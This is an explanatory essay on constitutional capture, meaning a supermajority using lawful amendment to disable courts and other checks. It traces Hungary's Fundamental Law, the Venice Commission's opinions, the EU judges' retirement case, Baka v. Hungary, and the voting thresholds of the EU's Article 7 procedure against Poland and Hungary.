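# External guarantors against domestic constitutional capture

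## What constitutional capture is and which outside bodies can respond

Constitutional capture is a government's use of lawful powers, including the power to amend the constitution, to take control of the institutions that check it. Courts, election commissions and public prosecutors are the usual targets. Most constitutions guard against this with an amendment threshold, a larger vote than an ordinary law needs, often two thirds of parliament. This protection fails when one party wins a supermajority, enough seats to meet the threshold alone, because it can then rewrite the rules that restrain it.

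Hungary is the standard example of constitutional capture. The Fidesz party won a supermajority in 2010 and passed a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, a year later. Since nobody inside the country could stop it, critics looked to external guarantors, which are outside states or bodies that have undertaken to protect a country's constitutional order or claim the authority to do so. A faction might one day use an AI advantage, meaning access to AI capabilities that its rivals and overseers lack, to reach the supermajority needed to amend a constitution, and its amendments would be just as lawful as Fidesz's.

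The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller coined the term "constitutional capture". *Constitutional Capture Revisited* (Müller, 2026) describes its aim as a government that faces fewer constraints and is less likely to lose power. Hungary's ruling party replaced the whole constitution. Poland's ruling party lacked the seats to amend the constitution between 2015 and 2023, so it targeted individual courts through statutes and appointments, which Müller calls "vandalism". He tentatively includes the early months of Donald Trump's second term, when, in his reading, the president simply bypassed parts of the constitution. The term therefore also covers plainly illegal acts, though capture is a harder case for outsiders when every step is legal.

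### A parliament of 100 seats

A hypothetical country has a single-chamber parliament of 100 seats. Voters fill 60 of them in single-member districts and 40 from party lists, in proportion to the vote. Amending the constitution takes 67 votes. A constitutional court of nine judges can strike down statutes, and parliament fills vacancies on the court by simple majority. Party A wins 48 percent of the vote against a divided opposition. It comes first in 48 districts and takes 19 list seats, which gives it exactly the 67 votes needed to amend the constitution.

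Party A's first amendment enlarges the court to fifteen judges, lowers the retirement age so that three sitting judges have to leave, and bars the court from reviewing constitutional amendments. Party A then fills nine seats, which gives its appointees a nine-to-six majority. The old court has little legal basis for objecting, because it reviews statutes against the constitution, and the amendment changes the constitution itself. A bold court might still strike the amendment down before the new judges arrive. Colombia's Constitutional Court once blocked an amendment that would have let President Álvaro Uribe seek a third consecutive term (Dixon and Landau 2022, *Healing Liberal Democracies*).

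A new electoral law then moves 20 seats from the lists to the districts and redraws the map to pack opposition voters into a few of them. Party A now needs only 44 percent of the vote to win 60 of the 80 districts. With 9 of the 20 list seats, it holds 69 of the 100 seats. The opposition sues, and the enlarged court upholds the law.

Party A then changes the amendment rule so that future amendments need 80 votes. It also writes the electoral map into the constitution and gives the judges and prosecutor it has just appointed twelve-year terms. Suppose the opposition wins the next election with 60 seats. It can form a government, but it cannot change the court, the map or the threshold, and the court can strike down its laws. Every step was legal, since each vote met the rule in force at the time.

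Kim Lane Scheppele reports in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) that Fidesz turned 53 percent of the vote in Hungary into 68 percent of the seats, and that a single two-thirds vote of the one chamber was enough to amend the constitution. She points out in *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy* that in single-chamber parliamentary systems like those of Hungary and Israel, the judiciary provides most of the separation of powers, so a ruling party that captures the courts holds nearly all state power.

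### Neither a coup nor an ordinary reform

Scheppele, a scholar of constitutional law, uses "autocratic legalism" to describe how a leader uses an election victory and legal change to dismantle the limits on power, rather than openly breaking the constitution as a coup does. Such leaders arrive with "a phalanx of lawyers" and leave a few opposition newspapers and weak parties standing, so that the country looks normal to a casual visitor. Scheppele separates two standards that usually coincide. Legalism requires parliament to follow the rules for making a law. Constitutionalism also requires the law to respect rights and keep power in check. Party A meets the standard of legalism at every step but not that of constitutionalism.

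Telling capture from reform is harder, because reformers use the same tools. Amendment lets a majority update an old text, overrule a court's reading of it, or renew public consent to the constitution as a whole. In 2013 the law professor David Landau coined the term "abusive constitutionalism" for the use of amendment and replacement to erode democracy. Under a test Landau later developed with Rosalind Dixon, a change is abusive, whatever its sponsors call it, if it undermines a "minimum core" of free and fair multiparty elections, political rights and freedoms, and basic institutional checks.

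Applying the test takes judgment, and people will dispute the results. In Ecuador, a temporary council created by a 2018 referendum removed all nine judges of the constitutional court on the ground that the previous president had picked them to serve his party. His supporters called the removal a coup. Dixon and Landau think the council was right about the judges, though they concede that the line between capture and repair can become murky. Treating every purge of a court as capture would mean condemning the repair of captured courts too.

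Comparison with other countries does not settle the matter either, and governments know this. In Scheppele's example, the United States tolerates gerrymandering but requires districts to have nearly equal populations. Germany lets district populations vary by up to 15 percent either way, but its proportional list seats correct the overall result. A government that combines American gerrymandering with German variation, without either safeguard, can steal an election using rules that each exist in a respectable democracy.

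Constitutional lawyers have proposed domestic defences, but Landau (2013), in *Abusive Constitutionalism*, judged the existing ones either difficult to use or easy for would-be autocrats to avoid. *Putting Abusive Constitutionalism and Populism in Perspective* accepts his diagnosis but calls his own remedies unviable and needlessly conservative, because they would largely give up on constituent assemblies and popular authorship of constitutions.

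### Why place a guarantee abroad

Party A could alter every check in its country because each was created by a text that Party A could amend. A national parliament cannot, by its own vote, add judges to a court created by treaty or shorten their terms. A government can still disobey such a court or withdraw from the treaty, but only openly, which spoils the appearance of normality.

Andrew Moravcsik (2000) argues in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* that governments give foreign judges this power in order to bind their own successors. A government that joins accepts a "sovereignty cost", since the judges may one day rule against its own laws, but it gains some protection against whoever governs next. Old, secure democracies gain little from this protection, and dictatorships do not want it. New democracies with strong enemies at home gain the most, so new democracies should be the most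 willing to join.

Moravcsik tested this on the negotiations of 1949 and 1950 over the European Convention on Human Rights. He counted a government as a supporter of binding enforcement if it wanted both the jurisdiction of an international court and the right of individuals to bring complaints to be mandatory. All six new democracies supported binding enforcement (Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany, which had no vote). Among the seven established democracies, only Belgium did, after a late change of position. Britain, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and the Scandinavian states declined, as did Greece and Turkey.

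The records of the debates also fit the theory. Hitler and Mussolini had both come to power by constitutional means, and in 1949 the Communists were the most popular party in France. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the convention's chief French advocate, asked whether fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international trial had followed the murder of the opposition deputy Giacomo Matteotti.

Still, this is one negotiation among fifteen governments. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, a later study, argues that the design of this and similar tests "prevents firm conclusions", mainly because the decisions examined need not give an institution real authority to monitor and publicise antidemocratic behaviour. That objection partly applies here, because Britain got both features moved into optional clauses. A government could therefore sign the convention without accepting the court's jurisdiction,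 though every member state later accepted both clauses.

The founders expected the court's judgments to warn the parliament, judges and public at home, who would then act. One German representative wanted a treaty obliging member states to come to each other's aid, apparently by force, if freedom were threatened in one of them, but the convention contains no such duty. Warnings from abroad work only if someone at home can still act on them, and capture takes that ability away from the people the founders were relying on.

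### The objection that outsiders have no mandate

Party A can object that voters elected it and did not elect the foreign judges. British officials made a similar complaint in 1950, when W. E. Beckett, legal adviser to the Foreign Office, found it inconceivable that any government would give an international court powers that Parliament would never give British judges. The objection is stronger against the European Union because many Europeans doubt that the Union itself is democratic.

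Müller (2015), in *Should the EU Protect Democracy and the Rule of Law*, replies that national parliaments freely voted to bind themselves and agreed on sanctions for breaking the rules. This is the same bargain Moravcsik describes, and a new supermajority can object that an earlier parliament struck it. Müller's stronger reply is that ministers from every member state help make EU law, which applies in all of them, so a captured government helps govern people who never voted for it. Those people have a stake in how that government came to power and whether it can lose power. This argument suits the EU well but carries less weight for a human rights court whose member states do not legislate for one another.

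The mandate also weakens as capture proceeds. Party A won its first 67 seats in an honest count under rules it had not written. Its 69 seats under the new map are much weaker evidence of what voters want. An outsider who steps in early therefore faces the objection when it is strongest, but waiting for better grounds may mean acting after the new rules are already in place.

### Two organisations and two courts

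Most outside responses to constitutional capture come from two European organisations with similar names. One is the European Union, which has 27 member states, makes binding law and spends a large common budget. Its highest court, the Court of Justice, sits in Luxembourg and rules on EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can sue a member state there for breaking that law, in a case called an infringement action.

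The Council of Europe is a separate, looser body of 46 states, including every EU member. It has no comparable lawmaking power or funds to withhold. Its European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg court) applies the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights. Individuals bring nearly all of the court's cases, and they must first try their domestic courts. The Council of Europe also includes the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional experts that issues advisory opinions.

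The EU has the most leverage over countries that have not yet joined, because it can refuse them membership. Its tools against member states are weaker. De Groot (2026) describes this problem, usually called the Copenhagen dilemma, in *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values*. Article 2 of the EU treaty lists the Union's founding values, including democracy and the rule of law. In 2015, Müller still saw very serious legal doubts about whether those values bound member states at all. The Court of Justice first found a free-standing breach of Article 2 in April 2026.

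### What an outside body can do

The powers of outside bodies run from advice to armed force. The table puts the weakest first.

| Power | Who has held it | What follows for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Venice Commission | Public criticism, which it may ignore |
| Declaring a breach | Strasbourg court, Court of Justice | A legal duty to put things right |
| Fining | Court of Justice, when a state disobeys a judgment | A lump sum, or payments until it complies |
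| Withholding money | EU, through budget conditionality, when rule-of-law breaches threaten its budget | Loss of funds until it reforms |
| Suspending rights | EU, under Article 7 of its treaty | Loss of its vote on EU decisions |
| Annulling laws | The international High Representative in Bosnia, from 1997 | The law lapses |
| Using force | West African states in the Gambia, 2017 | It yields or falls |

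Neither European court can delete an article from a national constitution. Each can rule that a state has broken its obligations, and the state must then change its own law. National constitutional courts sometimes resist. Muir, Van Nuffel and de Baere (2023) describe the Court of Justice's standoffs with the constitutional courts of Poland and Romania. Müller likens Article 7 to a moral quarantine that shields the other members from a government but leaves that government in charge at home. The Gambian president's refusal to leave office after losing an election was an open breach, clearly distinguishable from reform.

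These powers are ordered by legal reach, which doesn't reliably show how much a measure hurts a government. A government that depends on EU funds may fear a frozen payment more than losing its vote. Five questions help establish what a power achieved in a given case.

1. Did the body notice? Capture proceeds through technical changes that each look defensible, and an examiner who takes them one by one can miss the combination.
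2. Did it act in time? Hungary's constitutional court held out for about three years by Scheppele's account. The infringement action that ended in the April 2026 judgment took four years and nine months, on De Groot's dates.
3. Could it decide without the captured state or its allies? If a sanction needs every other government's consent, one friend is enough to block it.
4. Did its action cost the government anything? Money and votes are easy to count. Embarrassment is not, and a government that controls most of the news at home may feel little of it.
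5. Did anyone reverse the capture, and if so who? Müller thinks reversal less likely where a party has replaced the whole constitution. If a government retreats while still in office, outside pressure is a plausible cause. If voters remove it first, the guarantor's share in the result is much harder to establish.

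## Hungary's new constitution and the Venice Commission, 2010 to 2025

In April 2010, Fidesz and its junior ally, the Christian Democrats, won 52.7 percent of the party-list vote and 263 of parliament's 386 seats, more than the 258 needed to amend the constitution. Most of the seats beyond their proportional share came from the single-member districts, where the alliance won 173 of 176 against a divided opposition. The electoral rules dated from 1989 and Fidesz had not written them, so its supermajority came from an honest count, as Party A's first supermajority did.

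One obstacle remained. In 1995 a coalition of Socialists and liberals, which held 72 percent of the seats and could have written a constitution by itself, had added a clause that required four fifths of all members to approve the rules for drafting a new one. That meant 309 votes, far more than Fidesz had. But the clause did not cover its own repeal, so parliament could delete it with an ordinary two-thirds amendment, and did so in July 2010. A higher threshold is only as strong as the vote needed to remove it. (Party A's 80-vote rule would have to cover its own repeal to escape the same fate.)

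Until 2010 every party in parliament had one seat on the committee that nominated Constitutional Court judges, so government and opposition had to agree on names. The new majority filled the committee in proportion to each party's seats in parliament, which let Fidesz choose judges alone. In October 2010 the court struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on severance pay in the public sector. Within weeks parliament passed the tax again and amended the constitution so that the court could review tax and budget laws only on a few grounds, such as the right to life and human dignity. In 2011 parliament enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15.

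Fidesz and Christian Democrat members introduced a draft of the new constitution, the Fundamental Law, on 14 March 2011 and passed it with their own votes five weeks later, on 18 April. It entered into force on 1 January 2012. The Fundamental Law left many subjects to "cardinal laws", which parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote of the members present. A later government with an ordinary majority would therefore be unable to change Fidesz's rules on pensions, taxation and family policy, as well as those on courts.

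### Putting rejected laws into the constitution

In 2012 the judges who had joined before the takeover could still form a majority, and the court ruled against the government repeatedly. It rejected a narrow statutory definition of the family and a law that punished homeless people for living in public places. In December it annulled much of the Transitional Provisions, a long supplement to the Fundamental Law, because many of its rules were not transitional. In January 2013 it struck down restrictions on political advertising.

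Parliament answered on 11 March 2013 with the Fourth Amendment, which put most of the rejected content into the constitution, where the court could no longer strike it down. The amendment also limited the court to checking whether future amendments had followed the correct procedure, and cancelled the court's decisions from before 2012. *Main concerns regarding the 4th Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013), an analysis from the same week, argues that the cancellation practically barred references to the case law developed since the end of communism. The court later softened this by allowing itself to reuse its old reasoning where the text of the old and new constitutions matched.

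The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which is made up of national MPs, called it unacceptable to knowingly include in the amendment provisions that the court had already found unconstitutional or the Venice Commission had criticised. It added that a two-thirds majority does not free a ruling party from the duty to seek consensus. By then the Venice Commission had been examining Hungary's changes for two years.

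### How the Venice Commission works

The Council of Europe set up the Venice Commission in 1990. The commission's early work was helping post-communist states write constitutions. Member states nominate judges, law professors and senior officials, who sit as individuals and take no instructions. The commission gives opinions on request. A state's government, parliament or head of state can ask about its own laws. The Council of Europe's Secretary General, its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) and certain other international bodies, including the EU, can ask about a state's laws even if that state objects. Constitutional courts can request a legal brief for a pending case.

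Opposition parties and campaign groups cannot request an opinion from the Venice Commission themselves, so they have to persuade someone who can. In 2013 three Hungarian organisations wrote to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe to argue that the Commission should examine the Fourth Amendment, according to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Venice Commission Reexamines the Hungarian Fundamental Law* (2013). He requested an opinion, and the Commission's delegation met the three groups in Budapest that April.

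When the Venice Commission receives a request for an opinion, its president picks a few members as rapporteurs. They study the law in translation and visit the country, usually for less than a week, to meet ministers, judges, political parties and campaign groups. They write a draft, the government comments on it, and the full membership debates and adopts the text at a plenary session. When a parliament is moving fast, the requester can ask for an urgent opinion, which the rapporteurs send and publish before the plenary considers whether to endorse it.

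The Council of Europe commissioned a consultancy to evaluate the Venice Commission. Malan, Guasp Teschendorff and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the European Commission for Democracy through Law (Venice Commission)*, report that the Commission had never declined a request. They also found gaps in its procedures. For example, it had not published how it selects rapporteurs for a given opinion.

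The Venice Commission advises states but does not decide disputes between parties, and no treaty obliges a state to follow its opinions. In the Hungarian commentary *Sulyok a Velencei Bizottságnál is rossz helyen keresi vélt igazát*, Eörsi (2026) observes that the Commission comes to give an opinion, not to pass judgment, and that each side then tries to use the opinion to its own advantage. Fidesz gave way on some points while it governed, but Eörsi's statement that it ignored the opinions is close to the truth.

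### The opinion of 2011

The Hungarian government made the first request itself in February 2011, before parliament had a draft, asking three narrow questions that the Venice Commission's *Opinion on Three Legal Questions* (2011) answered a month later. The government asked whether the constitution should include rights from the EU's charter, what part review of laws before they take effect should play, and whether anyone should be able to challenge any law at the Constitutional Court, even a law that did not affect them. Hungary had long allowed such challenges, and much of the court's work came from them. Few European countries allow them, so the Venice Commission saw no European standard that required Hungary to keep them, and the Fundamental Law dropped them. Taken alone, the change was defensible, but it cut off the main route by which ordinary people had brought the new majority's laws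 to the court.

PACE's monitoring committee asked the Venice Commission for an opinion on the whole constitution a few weeks before parliament adopted it. Five rapporteurs visited Budapest a month after the vote. The commission's *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011) criticised the tight deadlines and the lack of real dialogue with the opposition. Its strongest criticism was of the constitution's more than 50 references to cardinal laws, which require a two-thirds majority. It accepted that requirement for basic rights or parliamentary procedure. Applying it across ordinary policy, it argued, makes elections meaningless, because a newly elected government may be unable to change its predecessor's laws. It warned that when detailed rules are locked in this way, "the principle of democracy itself is at risk".

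The rapporteurs noticed the main device of the capture before the Fundamental Law took effect, but their opinion was mild in tone. It welcomed a constitution founded on democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights, noted that the drafters had drawn on Poland, Finland, Switzerland and Austria, and recommended restricting the scope of cardinal laws. A government could quote the praise and treat the rest as technical advice. Hungary kept the cardinal laws. *The case of the Hungarian Government with the Venice Commission* (August 2011), an assessment by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, found that there had been no meaningful debate on the opinion in Hungary.

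Hungary conceded more on the administration of the courts. New laws had given wide powers over judges' careers to the president of a new National Judicial Office, whom parliament elected for nine years. The first president was married to a Fidesz politician who had helped draft the Fundamental Law. After the Venice Commission criticized the laws in March 2012, parliament reduced some of these powers. The Commission's rapporteurs reviewed the changes that autumn and found improvements, but still thought one person held too much power.

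### The opinion of 2013

The same five rapporteurs handled the Fourth Amendment, this time at the request of both the Secretary General and the Hungarian government. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013) is much harsher than its predecessor. According to the Council of Europe, it found that the amendment "seriously undermines the possibilities of constitutional review" and endangers checks and balances. The rapporteurs had previously treated cardinal laws as a drafting fault. They now saw these laws and the amendment as signs that the majority was using the constitution as a political tool, and that constitution-making no longer differed from ordinary politics. Two years of reviewing Hungary's changes seem to have helped them see how those changes combined.

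The Hungarian government contested the draft point by point. In its *Comments of the Government of Hungary on the Draft Opinion* (2013), it argued, for instance, that the disputed sentence on marriage and family did not legally define the family. The Venice Commission "warmly welcomed" the reply, and the government could quote those words. In a separate paper after the vote, the Hungarian government (2013) counted twelve Venice Commission opinions on its constitutional reforms in three years.

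In September 2013 parliament passed a Fifth Amendment that removed some of the provisions critics had attacked. It abolished the judicial office president's power to move cases from one court to another and the provision allowing a special tax to pay for adverse court judgments. It also loosened the restrictions on political advertising. It kept the restored family clause, the clause on homelessness, the cancellation of old case law, and the ban on reviewing the content of amendments.

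In April 2013 Viviane Reding, then the EU's justice commissioner, had told the European Parliament that three parts of the amendment might break EU law: the transfer of cases, the special tax and the advertising rules. Each could lead to an infringement action. Hungary gave way on the points where it risked a case before the Court of Justice, but kept the provisions that had done most to disable its own Constitutional Court. The Venice Commission was just as critical of those provisions, but no court could enforce its advice. This pattern is more consistent with fear of the Court of Justice than with respect for the Commission's advice, though it does not prove what ministers were thinking.

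### The Fifteenth Amendment

Fidesz used the method again twelve years later, when parliament adopted the Fifteenth Amendment on 14 April 2025 by 140 votes to 21. According to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026), the amendment declared that human beings are male or female and placed children's right to physical, mental and moral development above every other right except the right to life. The clause on children gave constitutional backing to a law banning gatherings with LGBT themes, which had been rushed through parliament in a day that March. While the amendment was still a bill, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) warned that this law effectively banned Budapest Pride, the city's annual LGBT march.

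The chair of PACE's equality committee requested an opinion on 26 May, according to the Venice Commission's notice of the request, *Hungary* (2025). A four-member delegation led by the Swedish law professor Iain Cameron went to Budapest in late August. *Visit of the delegation of the Venice Commission* (2025), an account of the meeting by Hungary's supreme court, the Curia, lists the restrictions on assembly among the main topics. At its plenary session of 9 and 10 October, the Commission adopted its opinion on the amendment's compatibility with international human rights standards.

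Budapest Pride had already gone ahead in June as a municipal event despite a police ban, and organisers put the crowd at 200,000 or more. In September police banned a march in Pécs, citing both the amended article of the Fundamental Law and the new statute, and the supreme court upheld the ban. The prosecutions continued after the opinion. ILGA-Europe reports that police questioned the Pécs organiser as a suspect on 28 October, less than three weeks after the plenary, and proposed charges against him in November and against Budapest's mayor in December. In February 2026 the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner was still asking Hungary to drop the charges and to amend or repeal the laws behind them, according to Agence Europe's *Commissioner for Human Rights calls on Hungary to stop repressing peaceful gatherings*.

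The dates of the main constitutional opinions show a recurring problem.

| Text | Parliament's vote | Rapporteurs' visit | Opinion adopted | Delay after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental Law | 18 April 2011 | 17–18 May 2011 | 17–18 June 2011 | 2 months |
| Fourth Amendment | 11 March 2013 | 11–12 April 2013 | 14–15 June 2013 | 3 months |
| Fifteenth Amendment | 14 April 2025 | 28–29 August 2025 | 9–10 October 2025 | 6 months |

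Each text spent about five weeks or less in parliament, while the Venice Commission needed roughly three to four and a half months from request to adoption. An ordinary opinion would have come too late even if requested on the day a bill appeared. The urgent procedure could produce an opinion in time if someone entitled to request one did so at once and the government were willing to wait for it, but a party with a supermajority has little reason to wait.

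### The judges who had to retire at 62

The Fundamental Law also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to the general pension age, then 62. Implementing rules forced out all judges over the new limit during 2012, about 270 in total, or nearly one in ten. Many of them led courts or chambers, and the new National Judicial Office had a decisive say over their replacements. The Venice Commission had questioned the change in its 2011 opinion, but this had no effect.

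In January 2012 the European Commission opened an infringement action over the lower retirement age for judges. It had no ready rule on the independence of national judges, so it used a directive from 2000 that bans age discrimination at work. Hungary replied that it wanted one pension age across the public sector and a better mix of ages among judges. On 6 November 2012 the Court of Justice accepted both aims as legitimate but rejected the means. It found that judges had planned their lives around retirement at 70 and got almost no time to adapt. The policy was also inconsistent, because it made judges retire at 62 when Hungary was about to raise the general pension age from 62 to 65. The Court also found that a sudden wave of departures would not produce a lasting balance of ages.

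The case took under ten months from the first formal letter because the court agreed to a fast-track procedure. Hungary's Constitutional Court had struck down the statutory retirement rule in July 2012, but that ruling did not by itself undo dismissals the president had already signed. In March 2013 parliament passed a law that set the judges' retirement age at 65, phased in over ten years, and offered the dismissed judges reinstatement or compensation. The European Commission closed its file that November.

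Some judges returned to the bench, which makes this the clearest success of the period. But the law restored court presidents and heads of chambers to their leadership posts only if the posts were still vacant, and most had been filled. Many judges took compensation instead. The ruling treated the purge as an employment dispute, so the remedy was to compensate individuals, and the government kept the leadership appointments it had gained. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) adds that Fidesz lifted a mandatory retirement age in 2013 so that five of its preferred Constitutional Court judges could stay, which suggests that the government cared less about age limits than about whose judges they removed.

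### Baka v. Hungary

András Baka had been a judge of the European Court of Human Rights for 17 years before Hungary's parliament elected him president of the Supreme Court in 2009, for a six-year term due to end in June 2015. As head of the judiciary, he publicly criticised several government plans, including a lower retirement age for judges, and he addressed parliament about them in November 2011. Within weeks, the governing majority passed rules that ended his presidency on 1 January 2012.

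The Fundamental Law renamed the Supreme Court the Kúria, and its Transitional Provisions ended the mandate of the court's president, András Baka, along with the old court. A new rule required the Kúria's president to have served at least five years as a judge in Hungary. Baka's years as a judge in Strasbourg did not count, so he was ineligible. Because his dismissal had constitutional rank, no Hungarian court could hear his complaint.

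Baka applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, where a chamber ruled for him in 2014. The Grand Chamber upheld both of his main complaints by fifteen votes to two in June 2016. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may keep disputes with its officials out of court if its law clearly excludes them and has good reason to. Hungary's law contained no such exclusion when Baka took office. The judges did not let Hungary use the measure he was challenging as the exclusion, because a state could then defeat any claim by writing the dismissal into a law of high enough rank. They therefore found that Hungary had denied him access to a court.

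On free speech, the court found that Baka's public criticism had prompted his dismissal, and that punishing it would discourage other judges from speaking. Government politicians had said as late as autumn 2011 that he would stay, and the proposals to remove him appeared after his criticism. This sequence shifted the burden of proof to the government, which gave no convincing alternative explanation.

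Baka won 70,000 euros in damages and 30,000 in costs. He remained an ordinary judge at the Kúria but did not get his office back, and his original term had ended a year before the final judgment. The judgment's lasting value is the principle that a measure's constitutional rank does not exempt it from the convention. Any later party with a supermajority has to take this principle into account, though the consequences for the state in this case were a finding against it and 100,000 euros to pay.

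The judgment also required Hungary to change its rules so that the same thing could not happen to another court leader, and for years afterwards the governments that supervise the execution of Strasbourg judgments complained that it had not done enough. Hungary's general record is poor. According to re:constitution's *Non-Implementation Reports*, 74 percent of Hungary's leading judgments from the previous ten years still awaited full implementation in January 2025, the highest share in the EU, where the overall figure was 45.7 percent. ("Leading" judgments are those that reveal a new problem in a country and usually call for reform.) Hungary also often failed to act on binding rulings about the harder structural problems.

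### How often governments follow the opinions

Malan and colleagues tried to measure compliance with the Venice Commission's opinions across all countries. They counted the opinions from 2018 to 2020 that the Commission's own progress reports described as reflected in national law.

| Year | Implemented, of those requested by states | Implemented, of those requested by Council of Europe bodies |
|---|---|---|
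| 2018 | 4 of 22 | 4 of 8 |
| 2019 | 4 of 18 | 0 of 7 |
| 2020 | 7 of 25 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 15 of 65 (23%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |

Overall, 19 of 88 opinions (22%) had a reported effect on legislation. This is closer to a minimum than to an estimate, because the Venice Commission does not track its recommendations systematically and the count assumes that opinions missing from the progress reports had no effect. Reforms can also take longer than the period covered. However, the count treats an opinion as implemented even if a state followed only part of it, and gives a minor statute the same weight as a whole constitution.

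The evaluators conclude that opinions work best when a government asks for them, and they point out that states had requested most of the implemented ones. But states had requested most of the opinions overall. If the opinions requested by Council of Europe bodies had succeeded at the same rate as those requested by states, about five would have succeeded instead of four. That difference is too small for the table to add much to the interviews, which support the conclusion. The conclusion is also plausible because a government that asks for advice is more likely to want it, and the bodies in Strasbourg tend to ask about the most contentious laws.

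A survey of officials, lawyers and others who had worked with the Venice Commission was more favorable. Of 79 respondents, 23 percent said their country had applied the recommendations to a large extent, 27 percent to some extent, and only 5 percent not at all. Most of the rest did not know or came from countries on which the Commission had issued no opinions. People who work with an institution may think better of it than its opponents do, and "to some extent" could describe Hungary in 2013. One respondent complained that important recommendations usually arrive after the law has passed, as they did in Hungary. The evaluators found that most of the Polish laws the Commission had examined remained in force without changes attributable to its opinions.

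### Opinions as evidence for bodies that can sanction

If a determined majority can ignore the Venice Commission's opinions, they may matter mainly because other institutions use them. A court or an executive that wants to act against a government needs an expert account of what the government did and why it is wrong, preferably from someone with no stake in the dispute. In *Baka*, the Grand Chamber set out the Commission's criticism of the rules that removed Baka from office. A European Parliament resolution text on the new constitution, in Greens/EFA's *Revised Hungarian Constitution*, drew on the Commission's 2011 opinion. PACE opened a monitoring procedure against Hungary in 2022, and its monitoring committee then requested five more opinions, on subjects from judicial reform to electoral law.

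The European Commission's *IPA III Results Framework Indicator Methodology Note* (2024), a guide to measuring the results of EU aid for countries that hope to join, includes an indicator for the number of Venice Commission recommendations that a country has implemented with EU support. Hungary can ignore the Venice Commission's advice without penalty, but in a candidate country such advice can become part of how the EU measures progress. Malan and colleagues likewise found that the EU and the International Monetary Fund give the Venice Commission leverage when they tie its opinions to accession talks or financial assistance.

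This view explains Hungary's behaviour in 2013 well, but it understates the effect of opinions where a government or court is willing to listen. According to the same evaluation, an opinion on how to read the deadlines for forming a government helped Moldova move to a stable government in its 2019 constitutional crisis. Even in Hungary, the Constitutional Court limited the application of the 2018 "Stop Soros" laws, which targeted people who help asylum seekers. The Venice Commission counts that 2019 judgment as reflecting its opinion. Bodies with real power also don't always need the evidence, and the Court of Justice decided the retirement case on an employment directive and Hungary's own pension plans.

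Relying on the Venice Commission's opinions as evidence also has drawbacks. The government under scrutiny can quote a sentence of praise or a "warm welcome" in its defence, and a sanctioning body may put off acting until the opinion arrives. That delay favours the majority when a change takes five weeks to pass. *What Orbán's departure means for Hungary and for Europe* (Csaky, 2026) reports that when Fidesz lost power in April 2026, its loyalists still filled the Constitutional Court, the Kúria, the prosecutor general's office and the media authority. The new government has since sent the Commission its own questions. *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg, 2026) reports that they are due for discussion on 11 and 12 December 2026.

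## Article 7 against Poland and Hungary, 2017 to 2026

The Venice Commission could only advise, but Article 7 of the EU treaty in principle lets other governments penalize a member state. If they find that it seriously and persistently breaches the Article 2 values, they can suspend its rights, including its vote on EU laws, while its obligations continue. The EU has opened the procedure twice, against Poland in 2017 and against Hungary in 2018. Governments did not vote on even the first stage in either case.

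Article 7 is the EU tool best suited to constitutional capture, partly because it reaches further than an infringement action. The European Parliament noted in *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary* (2025) that the procedure extends to areas that member states otherwise control themselves. A constitution is the obvious example. The constitutional and electoral system came first among the twelve areas of concern about Hungary that the Parliament listed in 2018, according to the Council of the EU's *General Affairs Council 16 June 2026, Luxembourg* (2026).

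### From a warning to a suspension

The Treaty of Amsterdam introduced the sanctions in 1999, and the Treaty of Nice added an earlier warning stage in 2003. The Commission, the European Parliament or a third of the member states can start the warning stage by sending a reasoned proposal to the Council, where one minister from each government sits, asking it to find "a clear risk of a serious breach". The Council must first hear the accused government and can send it recommendations. The Council can then make the finding, which carries no penalty, if four fifths of its own members vote for it and the Parliament consents.

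The European Council, the summit of national leaders, makes the next decision. The Commission or a third of the member states (but not the Parliament) can ask the leaders to find "a serious and persistent breach", even without an earlier finding of risk. The Parliament must consent again, and the leaders must be unanimous. Ministers can then suspend the state's rights by a qualified majority.

Under Article 354 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the accused state neither votes nor counts towards the total, which leaves 26 of the 27 members. A finding of clear risk needs four fifths of them, which is 20.8, so it takes 21 votes. Before Britain left in January 2020, the total without the accused state was 27, and the threshold was 22 because four fifths of 27 is 21.6. Published accounts that still give 22 are probably repeating the old figure or counting the accused state.

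Article 354 requires a suspension to have the support of at least 72 percent of the participating states, representing at least 65 percent of those states' population. With 26 states participating, at least 19 must vote in favor.

| Decision | Who can propose it | Votes needed out of 26 | States needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear risk of a serious breach | Commission, Parliament or 9 states | 21 | 6 |
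| Serious and persistent breach | Commission or 9 states | No vote against | 1 |
| Suspension of rights | The treaty does not specify | 19, with 65% of the population | 8, or fewer if they hold over 35% of the population |

Abstentions have different effects at each stage. Finding a clear risk requires the votes of four fifths of all ministers entitled to vote, so an abstention helps the accused state as much as a vote against. The leaders' finding must be unanimous, but abstentions do not prevent unanimity, so a government that wants to protect the accused state has to oppose the finding openly. Suspension takes fewer votes than finding a clear risk, but the leaders' unanimous finding must come first, and that is the hard part.

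Hungary and Poland could each veto that finding against the other, because Article 354 excludes only the state whose case is up for decision. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, promised as early as January 2016 that his country would never support sanctions against Poland. Scheppele proposed that year to proceed against both states at once and deny each a vote on the other. Her solution depends on a generous reading of the treaty, which uses the singular "the Member State in question". Even after Poland's government changed, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said in January 2024 that he would not agree to punish Hungary.

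The pact between Poland and Hungary offers much less protection at the warning stage. Each can give the other only one vote, so to block a finding, the state under scrutiny needs five more states to oppose it or abstain. Mutual protection explains why nobody seriously attempted sanctions, but it cannot explain why the Council never voted on whether there was a clear risk.

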